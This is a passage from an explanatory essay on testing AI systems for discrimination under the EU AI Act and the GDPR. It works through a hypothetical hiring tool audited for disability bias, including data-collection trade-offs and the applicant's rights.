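The main reply to Duell-Piening is that ignorance also harms disabled people. Van Bekkum illustrates this with an example based on a real audit of the Dutch student finance agency. In the example, a government body looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' house. None of these criteria is ethnicity itself, but any of them could be associated with it closely enough to act as a proxy, or stand-in. The body can check this only by comparing the criteria with data on students' ethnicity.

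*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes how companies without such data often release a system, then hurriedly redesign it after individuals report shocking failures. Less obvious discrimination can continue unnoticed. Some companies have a reason to prefer not knowing about it, because knowing without a plan to fix it exposes them to lawsuits. An individual who suspects discrimination can rarely prove it alone, since one rejection does not reveal a pattern.

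The privacy regulators also compared how many people each risk could affect. Testing for bias may expose sensitive details about a few hundred people, whereas an undetected bias can affect everyone the system is later used to assess. This comparison supports careful testing, but it does not entitle a company to impose the risk of exposure on people who would have refused it.

Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that companies collecting data may put people in the wrong categories, use the data in ways people did not expect, or expand surveillance in the name of fairness. Communities may lose the power to define unfair treatment if companies reduce it to a gap between two numbers. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* cautions that even with sensitive data, developers may be unable to build a system that does not discriminate.

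The method of collection affects these risks. Asking people directly gives them the most control and probably produces the most accurate data, but many will not reply. Having workers label people produces fuller but less accurate data. Software that guesses people's characteristics is cheap and common, but Andrus and Villeneuve consider it among the riskiest methods for accuracy and privacy. Article 4a does not specify a method. A company that trained software to guess which applicants were disabled, to test for bias, could also use that software to reject them.

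### Checking a hiring tool for disability bias

Suppose a provider sells software that reads CVs, marks a timed online test and recommends applicants for interview. Employers use the software, but the provider runs the website where people apply. The provider suspects that the software penalises disabled people.

Article 4a requires the provider to consider less sensitive data first. It could invent pairs of CVs identical except that one has a two-year gap in employment. Illness or treatment can keep people out of work, so if the software consistently gives the CV with the gap a lower score, the provider has found a likely source of bias without learning anything about a real person. But invented CVs can reveal only the problems the provider thinks to test for. They might miss the extra seconds that a blind applicant needs to work through the timed test with a screen reader.

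If the provider records this as its reason, it has a good case for asking real applicants. It adds an optional disability question on a separate page, which 2,000 people reach.

| Answer | Applicants | Recommended for interview | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| Disabled | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| No answer | 200 | Not used in the comparison | – |

Chance would almost never produce a difference this large between groups of this size. The difference alone does not prove illegal discrimination, because the groups might differ in relevant qualifications, but it gives the provider strong reason to investigate. The provider removes employment gaps from the inputs and runs the software again. It now recommends 52 of the 200 disabled applicants, or 26%, while the rate for the others stays at 30%. The disability records have helped the provider correct the bias without training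 the model on them.

The remaining gap of four points could easily be due to chance, but the average may hide a worse problem for blind applicants. Only eight of the 200 disabled applicants are blind, and the software recommends one of them. Even if each had a 30% chance of being recommended, the software would recommend at most one about a quarter of the time. Estimating the rate for blind applicants to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 80 of them, and finding that many would mean asking some 20,000 applicants. The provider could instead pay blind volunteers to take the test. They could refuse more freely because no job would be at stake, but they might differ from people who want the job.

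The law allows the provider to run this check now. The provider must not show the answers to the employer and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The employer may run its own check, for instance if it suspects that its cut-off score excludes disabled people, but Article 4a does not require it to.

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a new or significantly changed tool will also have to use sufficiently representative data, check for bias, take measures to correct any it finds, and plan for gaps such as the shortage of blind applicants. Article 10 does not require identical recommendation rates for disabled and non-disabled people. Offering everyone an untimed version of the test might help more than collecting more data, and nobody would have to disclose a disability to use it. Duell-Piening mentions a similar alternative, in which systems adapt to individuals instead of classifying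 them.

A disabled applicant can leave the question blank, because nothing in Article 4a requires an answer. If the provider relies on her consent, she can withdraw it later, and consent would not be valid if refusing meant losing the chance of an interview. She has less control over information the provider already holds, such as an earlier request for extra time. The provider may use that information without her consent if this is strictly necessary for the bias check. The GDPR still applies, so the provider must generally tell her about this use. She may be able to object, but the provider can sometimes continue anyway.

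It is harder for her to refuse assessment by the software, because neither Article 10 nor Article 4a gives her a right to a human assessor. The GDPR restricts important decisions made solely by automation, but it allows exceptions and may not help if a recruiter genuinely reviews each recommendation. National law may protect her better, since the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Canada's voluntary standard would let her decline the AI assessment and choose an equally convenient alternative.
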